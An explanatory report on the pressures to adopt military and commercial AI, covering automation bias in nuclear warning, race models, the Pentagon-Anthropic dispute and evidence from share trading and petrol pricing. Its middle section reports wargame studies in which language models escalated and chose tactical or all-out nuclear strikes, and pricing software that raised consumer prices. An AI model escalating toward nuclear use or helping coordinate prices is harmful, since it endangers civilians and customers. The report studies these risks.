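The probability that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm is real only about 1 per cent of the time. If the chance rises to one in 1,000 during a crisis, an alarm is real about 91 per cent of the time. But false alarms may also become more common in a crisis, when both sides are moving forces and trying to deceive each other's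 sensors. If they became 100 times as common, an alarm during the crisis would be real only about 9 per cent of the time.

Developers can't measure these rates properly. Horowitz notes that they would have to train the software on simulated nuclear attacks because there is no large dataset of real ones. The software might then fail if a real crisis looked different from the simulations, or a hacker might fool it.

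A human check helps only if the person is willing to overrule the machine. People tend to trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, cited by Horowitz, people monitored a set of instruments, and some of these people also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events when the aid didn't alert them, and they followed its bad advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. In 2003, misplaced confidence in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe led to deadly attacks on friendly forces.

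*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These promises don't address automation bias, because a president could keep full control and still act on a mistaken warning from an automated system.

AI could also speed up conventional war, leaving governments less time to make decisions. A government that expects to lose a war within hours may worry that it will have no chance to use its nuclear weapons. It could then plan to launch on warning, before incoming warheads land, or let commanders fire without a new order. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that there would be less time for a hotline call. Horowitz also mentions that if nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, an attack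 meant to win a conventional battle could put nuclear weapons at risk.

Faster software can also give leaders more time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 10 to confirm the launch, the president has at most 20 minutes to decide. Software that confirmed the launch in 2 minutes would leave up to 28. AI's effect on the safety of a crisis therefore depends partly on whether governments use the extra minutes to think or to launch sooner.

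### Which states are likely to automate

Horowitz, who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that a state's confidence in its second-strike capability will influence how it uses AI. A state that expects its nuclear weapons to survive an attack has little reason to use AI to speed up its decisions, but one that fears losing them in the first minutes of a war may accept a less reliable system in order to respond faster.

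The danger also changes as people gain experience with a technology. Horowitz expects the greatest risk early on, when armed forces may trust AI too much. After some accidents, they may trust it too little and ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm. With more experience, their trust should better match the system's actual performance. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence in it.

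Horowitz uses examples to support the link between second-strike confidence and automation. American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into the core of their nuclear systems. In 2016 the general in charge of US bombers said he wanted a crew on board the new B-21, particularly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia, which sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's, has pursued Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed nuclear-armed bombers without crews. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might also find automation tempting, but he cites no such programmes in either country.

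The Soviet Perimeter system is an older example of automation. According to most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't respond. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to test his argument, and the examples he gives have other explanations. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, so its interest in automation may have more to do with weak conventional forces than with doubts about its ability to retaliate. Horowitz also argues that autocratic leaders may automate because they distrust their own soldiers, which would explain Russia and North Korea equally well. China could provide a better test. If Horowitz is right, China should become less willing to take risks with automation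 if its growing arsenal makes it more confident of surviving an attack, even though its political system stays the same.

If he is right, better submarine-hunting software could be dangerous even if it never found a submarine, because a rival might lose confidence in its own forces and then automate its response.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun testing what AI advisers might recommend by putting language models into invented crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models run imaginary countries. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated, some got into arms races, and a few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The escalation was often sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

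The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with details of the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether the models would be quicker than people to use nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, both models predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and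 the other side couldn't tell that this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning weapons for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
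| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates GPT-5.2's aggression, because both of its all-out wars resulted from the accident rule. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In one game, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned them into an all-out attack, and a real opponent would have seen only that attack.

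None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level action, the other side reduced its own level of escalation only a quarter of the time. Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, but escalated sharply and won 75 per cent of its games when there was one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may have contributed to the change. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint just before GPT-5.2 escalated, which shows how a rival's past behaviour can mislead a forecaster.

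The rules probably explain much of the escalation. A side gained territory by choosing a more extreme action than its opponent and won once it had enough, so a model that made concessions would tend to lose. Nobody in the game had to live with the results of a nuclear war. The games are better evidence that models will use nuclear weapons when the rules reward it than that they would recommend nuclear use to a real president.

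Two studies from August 2026 show how much results depend on the set-up. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a single decision, with 30 runs for each combination of scenario and language. The models advised a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching always won the game, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. The game therefore tested willingness to attack a defenceless opponent, not deterrence.

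GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English when it was already winning, and in none in Japanese. With the same English prompt, the rate rose to 93 per cent when Touchent told Claude to do all its reasoning in English, and was 37 per cent when it was told to reason in Japanese.

Jensen and colleagues, of the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, used more realistic questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country that each model advised. They asked eight models each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

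Almost all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but in only 1.9 per cent of its answers. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. That might reflect a prejudice about the country, or a reasonable judgement that a weak state relies more on nuclear threats.

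GPT-5.2 was tested in all three 2026 experiments. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games, launched in nearly every run of Touchent's, and recommended nuclear use in at most 1.9 per cent of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. A single measure of a model's aggressiveness would therefore mean very little without a description of the test.

None of the three experiments had human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better under the same rules. Payne points out that no country has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, but adds that this may be partly luck. The experiments also leave out the leader who receives the advice. A president might ignore a reckless recommendation, or follow it because the software had been right many times before.

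The models' inconsistency may be a more useful finding than their aggression, because their answers vary even when the question stays the same. Jensen and colleagues collected five answers to each escalation question, and all five agreed on only 43 per cent of the questions. An officer who asked once would not know that the next answer might be different. A rival would also find it hard to predict the advice, even with an exact copy of an open-weight model. The rival could ask the copy the same question many times and learn how often it recommended a nuclear threat, but not which answer the other government had received.

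## Are armed forces under pressure to adopt AI quickly?

An army that finds its AI advisers inconsistent could keep testing them until they improve. Many officials think they can't afford the delay, and their reasoning has four steps:

1. A rival may gain a large military advantage from AI.
2. Outsiders can't measure that advantage until a war reveals it.
3. A country that falls behind could lose the war.
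4. Armed forces should therefore adopt AI before they finish testing it.

The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth follows only if a partly tested system is better than the one it replaces. A rival's progress makes a good system more valuable, but it does not make a bad one more reliable.

### A race in which precautions slow you down

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far teams racing to build the first very powerful AI would cut their precautions to win.

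Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety effort s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

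In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own safety effort. Suppose two teams each know both teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s on average, where s is the leader's safety effort. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own safety effort to just under s − Δ, which is also what winning would then be worth. It has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to the maximum of 1 if Δ/e is higher.

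When e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety effort of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. A lead of 0.9 reduces that chance to 10 per cent, so close races are much more dangerous than races with a clear leader.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + e), so weak teams take the biggest risks. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose μ/2e, again up to 1. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

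| Enmity (e) | Highest possible capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know nothing. A team that knows nothing expects to win half the time without cutting precautions, and cutting them would spoil some of those wins.

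When teams also know their rival's capability, the danger is higher in two rows, lower in one and unchanged in the other. If teams know only their own capability, the winner can be reckless only if it is weak, which means both teams are weak. If they know both capabilities, the winner can be reckless whenever the teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger, although they acknowledge exceptions when enmity is low.

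More competitors can also make the race much more dangerous. With e at 1, μ at 2 and no information, the chance of disaster is zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five.

### Adding luck to the race

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. A country whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

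1 / (1 + exp(−md)).

The parameter m, called the decisiveness of the race, determines how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6, and 98 per cent if m is 20.

When a race is less decisive (m is low), cutting precautions barely improves a country's chances, so it has little reason to cut them. Risk therefore tends to rise with decisiveness. The new model also changes the result about information. If the race is very decisive, knowing the rival's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own. In the example the paper plots, the switch comes at m = 6. In less decisive races, openness makes disaster less likely because countries that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

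A better estimate of a rival's AI could therefore make a government either calmer or more reckless, depending on m, which nobody has measured for military AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that m is hard to quantify and look for historical evidence of it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily and keeping its work secret. They attribute the change to a more decisive race, but the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which could explain the spending and secrecy just as well.

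Both models describe a single race with one winner and a disaster that harms everyone equally. Armed forces, however, update their software many times, and much of the harm from a bad targeting tool falls on the force that uses it and on nearby civilians. A force that expects to suffer from its own mistakes has more reason to test its software than the teams in these models do.

### When an unreliable system is worth the gamble

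Suppose a country has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war with its present equipment. A new AI system would raise this to 70 per cent if it worked and cut it to 10 per cent if it failed. If the system has a one in five chance of failing, adopting it lowers the country's overall chance of winning to 58 per cent. The country should keep testing the system, even if its rival has already adopted something similar.

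A country with only a 10 per cent chance of winning has less to lose. If the system would either raise that chance to 20 per cent or cut it to zero, adopting it gives the country an average chance of 16 per cent. A country that thinks it is losing is therefore under the most pressure to adopt early. Horowitz argues by the same logic that insecure nuclear powers are more likely to automate.

The models don't all make the same predictions about countries that are behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that if hostility is moderate, the country that is behind waits to use the technology until it has caught up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in that model a larger gap between the countries raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low.

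### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

American policy now comes close to the four-step argument. In January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the name the Trump administration gave the Pentagon in 2025. Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend, but Hegseth didn't define the word and may have meant agreement between Pentagon offices. He put speed first under either meaning.

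The strategy orders officials to remove "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification, and to weigh risks as if the country were at war. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in law. Seven leading projects must report progress monthly. One aims to turn intelligence about enemy weapons into new American weapons "in hours not years", and another is meant to give three million staff access to AI models. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

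Hegseth asked for regular figures on speed, usage and effect on missions, but not on errors. This gives project managers, who must report deployment speed every month, a reason to deploy early. But the law still requires testing, and a project that failed badly in front of senior officials could hurt its manager's career.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The strategy also requires AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. This led to a conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude models American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet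 carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The two sides therefore disagreed about both whether the system was ready and who should decide.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either ban it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, since the first treats the company as too dangerous to use and the second treats it as essential. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the ban. The air war against Iran began the next day, and American planners relied on Claude through Maven during it.

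Removing Claude was slow. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month to begin replacing the Anthropic tools in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The final deadline slipped from 27 August to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force took about a month and a half to issue its own order of less than a page. Contractors also struggled to identify which of their programs relied on Anthropic, because software companies build on one another's products.

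In July the Air Force warned contractors to remove everything made by Anthropic by 1 September, but within a month they learned they could ignore the warning for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which does much of the government's hacking and code-breaking, meanwhile kept access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Its senior officials argued that finding flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without the model. One recently departed official said giving it up would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

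The Pentagon continued replacing Claude in its own classified systems. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in September that about 90 per cent of the work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes so often.

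Two courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models, and its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust the company. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude as a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

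The Pentagon's concern about control is reasonable, because a commander can't plan confidently around software that might become unavailable. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that the district court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. However, the court found that Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude.

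The Pentagon wanted to move fast, but it seems to have cared even more about controlling its suppliers. The government banned a supplier whose product the defence secretary had just praised for its "exquisite capabilities", which it probably would not have done if it thought any delay could be fatal. But the Pentagon had other American companies to turn to, so it may have expected to lose little. The NSA kept its access to a model that its officials thought would be hard to do without.

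### What slows adoption down

An armed force can install a model long before most of its people can use it well. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues in an interview that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared a force that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut".

*U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* cites a Pentagon official who said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. But another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. This official couldn't build agents or use AI in an email inbox on the military's unclassified AI platform. One person's impression is weak evidence for a twelvefold difference, but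 it shows how a force could have the newest model and get little from it.

Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that the American armed forces have to overcome. AI already plays a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support, but according to GovAI's summary of the paper, wider adoption is likely to be more difficult, especially for physical autonomous systems. Funding may also be a problem, as Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*.

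Some of the delay comes from caution, which can be useful. Officers generally want weapons that behave predictably, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* treats this preference as a counterweight to wartime pressure. The paper argues that the danger depends on how much speed and capability a force has to give up for safety. If a safe system is nearly as fast and capable as an unsafe one, even a frightened government has little reason to use the unsafe one.

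### China's armed forces

China's leaders also want military AI quickly. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up its development of uncrewed, intelligent combat capabilities. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese military procurement notices had mentioned DeepSeek's models. It also reported that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed a system using DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Like the speeds in the American DASH experiments, this speed is little evidence of the quality of the answers.

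Chinese experts have also had doubts about military AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language articles on AI and warfare. The experts who wrote them thought that technical problems, including poor data and inadequate testing, could keep China from getting the full benefit of military AI. The articles are older than today's models, and experts who want more funding have a reason to emphasise problems. Still, American officials who imagine a rival adopting AI without hesitation are probably wrong.

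Some Chinese officials have privately discussed arms control for AI, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, says China has refused to engage on nuclear arms control and missile defence but seems more interested in talks on AI because it recognises that the United States may be ahead. If he is right, China's government may feel the same pressure as Washington to adopt AI quickly, and have more reason to think it is behind.

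### An arms race or modernisation?

Hegseth used the phrase "AI arms race" in a passage about making software components easy to replace. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that Hegseth assumed there was a race without arguing for it. Singh adds that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning, so the figures come from people who profit from them. This second objection goes too far for public models, which government evaluators can test, but it is much stronger against claims about unreleased models.

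Others doubt that "race" is the right word. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former Pentagon official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI didn't fit the usual definition of an arms race, in which rivals build up their forces unusually fast in response to each other. On this view, armed forces are modernising with a general-purpose technology, much as they did with computers. But Scharre also warned that belief in a race could lead countries to test their systems less thoroughly. Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (June 2026) discusses why the two countries have chosen different AI strategies. These differences make it harder to say what either would have to do to win.

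If China slowed down, a United States that was only modernising would carry on as before, while one that was racing could take more time. Some American behaviour looks like modernisation. Hegseth wrote that the pace of commercial AI was driving the race, and Michael complained that the department had "historically not deployed AI to its full potential", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Both would be reasons to hurry even without a rival. But when more than 1,300 AI workers called for slower development, some people in the administration replied by asking about China, because they feared losing a lead they believed was about six months.

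That six-month figure has some basis in tests of Chinese models, although published estimates vary widely. There is much less public evidence about what Chinese forces can do with those models. Hegseth's strategy gives no figure for any rival's military gains and describes the United States as already ahead, though its classified annex may contain better evidence. Judging by public evidence, the pressure on American forces comes from rapid commercial progress, their own experience with tools like Maven, and unverified beliefs about China.

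Beliefs about a rival's progress can be reasonable and still turn out to be wrong. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the American project. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

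## Are firms and national economies under the same pressure?

A company that falls behind in AI can usually buy the same software as its rival, copy it or cut prices, while an army may not learn that it is behind until it loses a battle. Companies should therefore find it easier to wait, but two well-measured cases of automated competition suggest that this depends on the market. Share traders spent heavily just to keep up with one another, while pricing software let petrol stations charge customers more.

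### The speed race in share trading

People handled most financial trades until the early 2000s, but computers now handle nearly all of them. Suppose the price of a contract tied to the American stock market jumps in Chicago. For an instant, traders elsewhere are still offering related shares at the old price. The first trader to buy at that price, before the seller cancels the offer, makes a nearly certain profit. Economists call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a computer responds.

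*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using nine weeks of full message records from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. These records include failed attempts to trade or cancel. Ordinary market data leave out those attempts, so they don't show who lost a race, or even that there was one.

A typical FTSE 100 company, one of the 100 largest listed in London, had 537 races a day in its shares, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22 per cent of trading volume, and the researchers estimate that they are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

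The $5 billion is the prize, not what traders spend on speed, which includes microwave links, undersea cables, specialised hardware and property next to exchanges. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equally fast firms share a prize of 10 a year, and a faster link costs 3 a year. Without the link, each firm gets 5. If only one buys it, that firm gets 7 and its rival gets nothing. If both buy it, each gets 2. Each firm is better off buying the link whatever its rival does, so both buy it, and together they spend 6 a year without either getting ahead.

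Investors pay for this too, because firms that offer to trade set slightly worse prices to cover what they lose in races. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending the races would cut this cost of trading by 17 per cent, or about £50 out of a little over £300 on a £1 million trade. The switch from people to computers made trading much cheaper, but most of that gain came in the early years, before firms were competing over microseconds.

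Financial exchanges could stop the race for speed among traders by changing a rule. They now process orders one at a time as they arrive, which makes a microsecond's lead valuable. If they collected orders for a short interval and processed them together, that lead would be worth nothing. Rival armies have no common authority that can change the rules for all of them.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

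Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. It learns from past sales and rivals' prices, and its developers say most customers let it set prices without human approval. German stations must report price changes immediately to a public database, so the software can track every local competitor's prices.

Assad, Clark and colleagues had no list of the stations that had bought the pricing software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) they identified likely adopters by looking for sudden changes in how stations set prices. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain that a station counted as an adopter if at least two measures of its pricing, such as how often it changed prices and how fast it reacted to rivals, shifted within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

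A well-run station might both buy the software and earn more for other reasons. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They found that the software raised margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15 per cent on average. The effect depended heavily on local competition:

| Local market | Change in margins |
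|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two or three stations, only some adopt | No increase |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Almost 40% higher |

Fast reactions can explain this pattern. Suppose two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €10 an hour. If one cuts its margin to 8 cents and takes all the customers, it earns €16 an hour until the other matches the cut, and then each earns €8. If the rival takes six hours to react, the first station gains €36 and would lose that gain only after another 18 hours at the lower price. If the rival's software reacts in five minutes, the first station gains 50 cents and loses it over the next 15 minutes. A station that expects this has little reason to cut its price.

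The stations behaved much as this example predicts. In markets where all of them had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to match a price rise. An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), found that margins in two-station markets started rising only about a year after both stations had adopted it, perhaps because the software needed time to learn. Prices in these markets rose by 4 cents a litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

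The researchers could not tell whether competing stations had bought the same program. If the stations had, its supplier might have helped coordinate their prices. Plaintiffs in more than 20 American lawsuits have accused the software company RealPage of helping landlords coordinate rents in this way.

The petrol stations had much less reason than the share traders to fear a rival's software. In markets with two stations, average margins did not change when only one adopted the software, so there is no sign that the other had to cut prices to keep up. But the study measured margins rather than sales, and a lone adopter may have won some customers.

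### Business adoption in late 2026

If most firms thought a rival's AI was an urgent threat, more of them would probably be using AI by now. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 per cent.

A larger share of employees than of businesses use AI, partly because large firms employ so many people. Gallup, in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), found that 53 per cent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it every day.

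The effect on profits is harder to interpret. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. AI may be doing little for the others, or competition may be forcing them to pass the savings on to customers. Suppose AI saves each of two delivery firms £1 a parcel, and they compete until the price falls by £1. Neither firm's profit changes, but a firm that had refused to adopt AI would make £1 less on every parcel. Firms can therefore be under strong pressure to adopt a technology that never raises their profits.

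None of these figures separates fear of competitors from other motives for buying AI. A firm might buy it because a competitor has it, because it saves money, or because staff ask for it. Researchers could separate these motives by studying firms whose rivals adopted AI for a reason that didn't apply to the firms themselves. For example, if a petrol brand's head office told all its stations to use pricing software, researchers could check whether nearby independent stations soon bought it too.

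### Why American firms use Chinese models

The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China gives more direct evidence of what firms want. The committees questioned three American companies and found that firms were using Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, easy to customise and performed nearly as well as the best.

Airbnb told US lawmakers that it uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The food delivery company DoorDash said it has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies said they have not paid the Chinese developers anything.

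These companies want to save money on routine work that doesn't need the best model. One investor told Axios, in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of business queries. Mozilla's technology chief said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. If both are right and all queries now cost about the same, a firm that switched those queries would cut its bill by up to about 93 per cent. An army has less freedom to use a second-best model if its opponent might have the best one.

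It is hard to say how common this is. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that in July, 6.1 per cent of AI-buying firms in one company's spending data paid for platforms that offer open and Chinese models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. That figure leaves out firms that run downloaded models on their own servers, and it includes some that use only American open models. Lambert and Brand (2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 on measures such as downloads, but a download doesn't show whether a firm used the model.

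Price competition can also lead firms to take risks with security. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026), expects companies to ignore security and safety "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". The evidence from the three companies is less alarming. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

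The committees also fear dependence on Chinese models, which they compare to equipment from the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. American networks bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later spent $5 billion to replace it. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A firm can also keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. The comparison therefore looks too pessimistic for most uses, although the committees are right that a model hidden inside another product is harder to find than a radio on a cell tower.

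Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor, built Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K3. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. Until then, a competitor who tested Composer 2 would probably have overestimated how good Anysphere was at building models from scratch.

### AI developers

Companies that develop AI are under the most direct pressure, because their customers can switch to a better model almost immediately. They also have the most to gain from shortening safety tests, which can delay a release by months.

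Some evidence suggests that rivalry has shortened testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups for safety tests from months to days, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both could be true, since a day of automated tests can cover more questions than a month of manual ones. But automated tests mostly cover dangers that people have already thought of, and testers need time to find new ones.

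The same month, OpenAI said in its revised safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. Checking first is a sensible precaution against relaxing its rules because of a rumour, but OpenAI would still have to judge a rival's safeguards from outside. If several companies had similar policies, one careless release could also lead all of them to lower their standards.

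Firms sometimes resist competitive pressure. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, although a wider release would have brought in more customers. The historian Niall Ferguson therefore goes too far when he writes that the only constraints on the races between AI companies and between the superpowers are "financial and physical" (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). But a company that holds back a model can still use it to help build the next one, so it can delay a release and stay in the race.

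The speed of Chinese releases is weaker evidence. Z.ai's quick releases fit the prediction that competitors who are behind take fewer precautions, but American companies may delay theirs partly for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

To separate rivalry from other causes, researchers would need to know how long each company had planned to test a model and whether it shortened the tests after a competitor announced a release. Companies have those records but rarely publish them.

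### What 10 per cent growth would require

Governments worry about AI companies partly because they expect AI to make whole economies grow faster. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and AI lets one grow by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 2 per cent. After ten years, the first would be 2.13 times as large as the second. If both spent the same share of output on their armed forces, the first would also have more than twice the second's military budget.

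China grew at nearly 10 per cent a year for about three decades, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had. A country at the technological frontier would have to grow that fast without anyone to copy.

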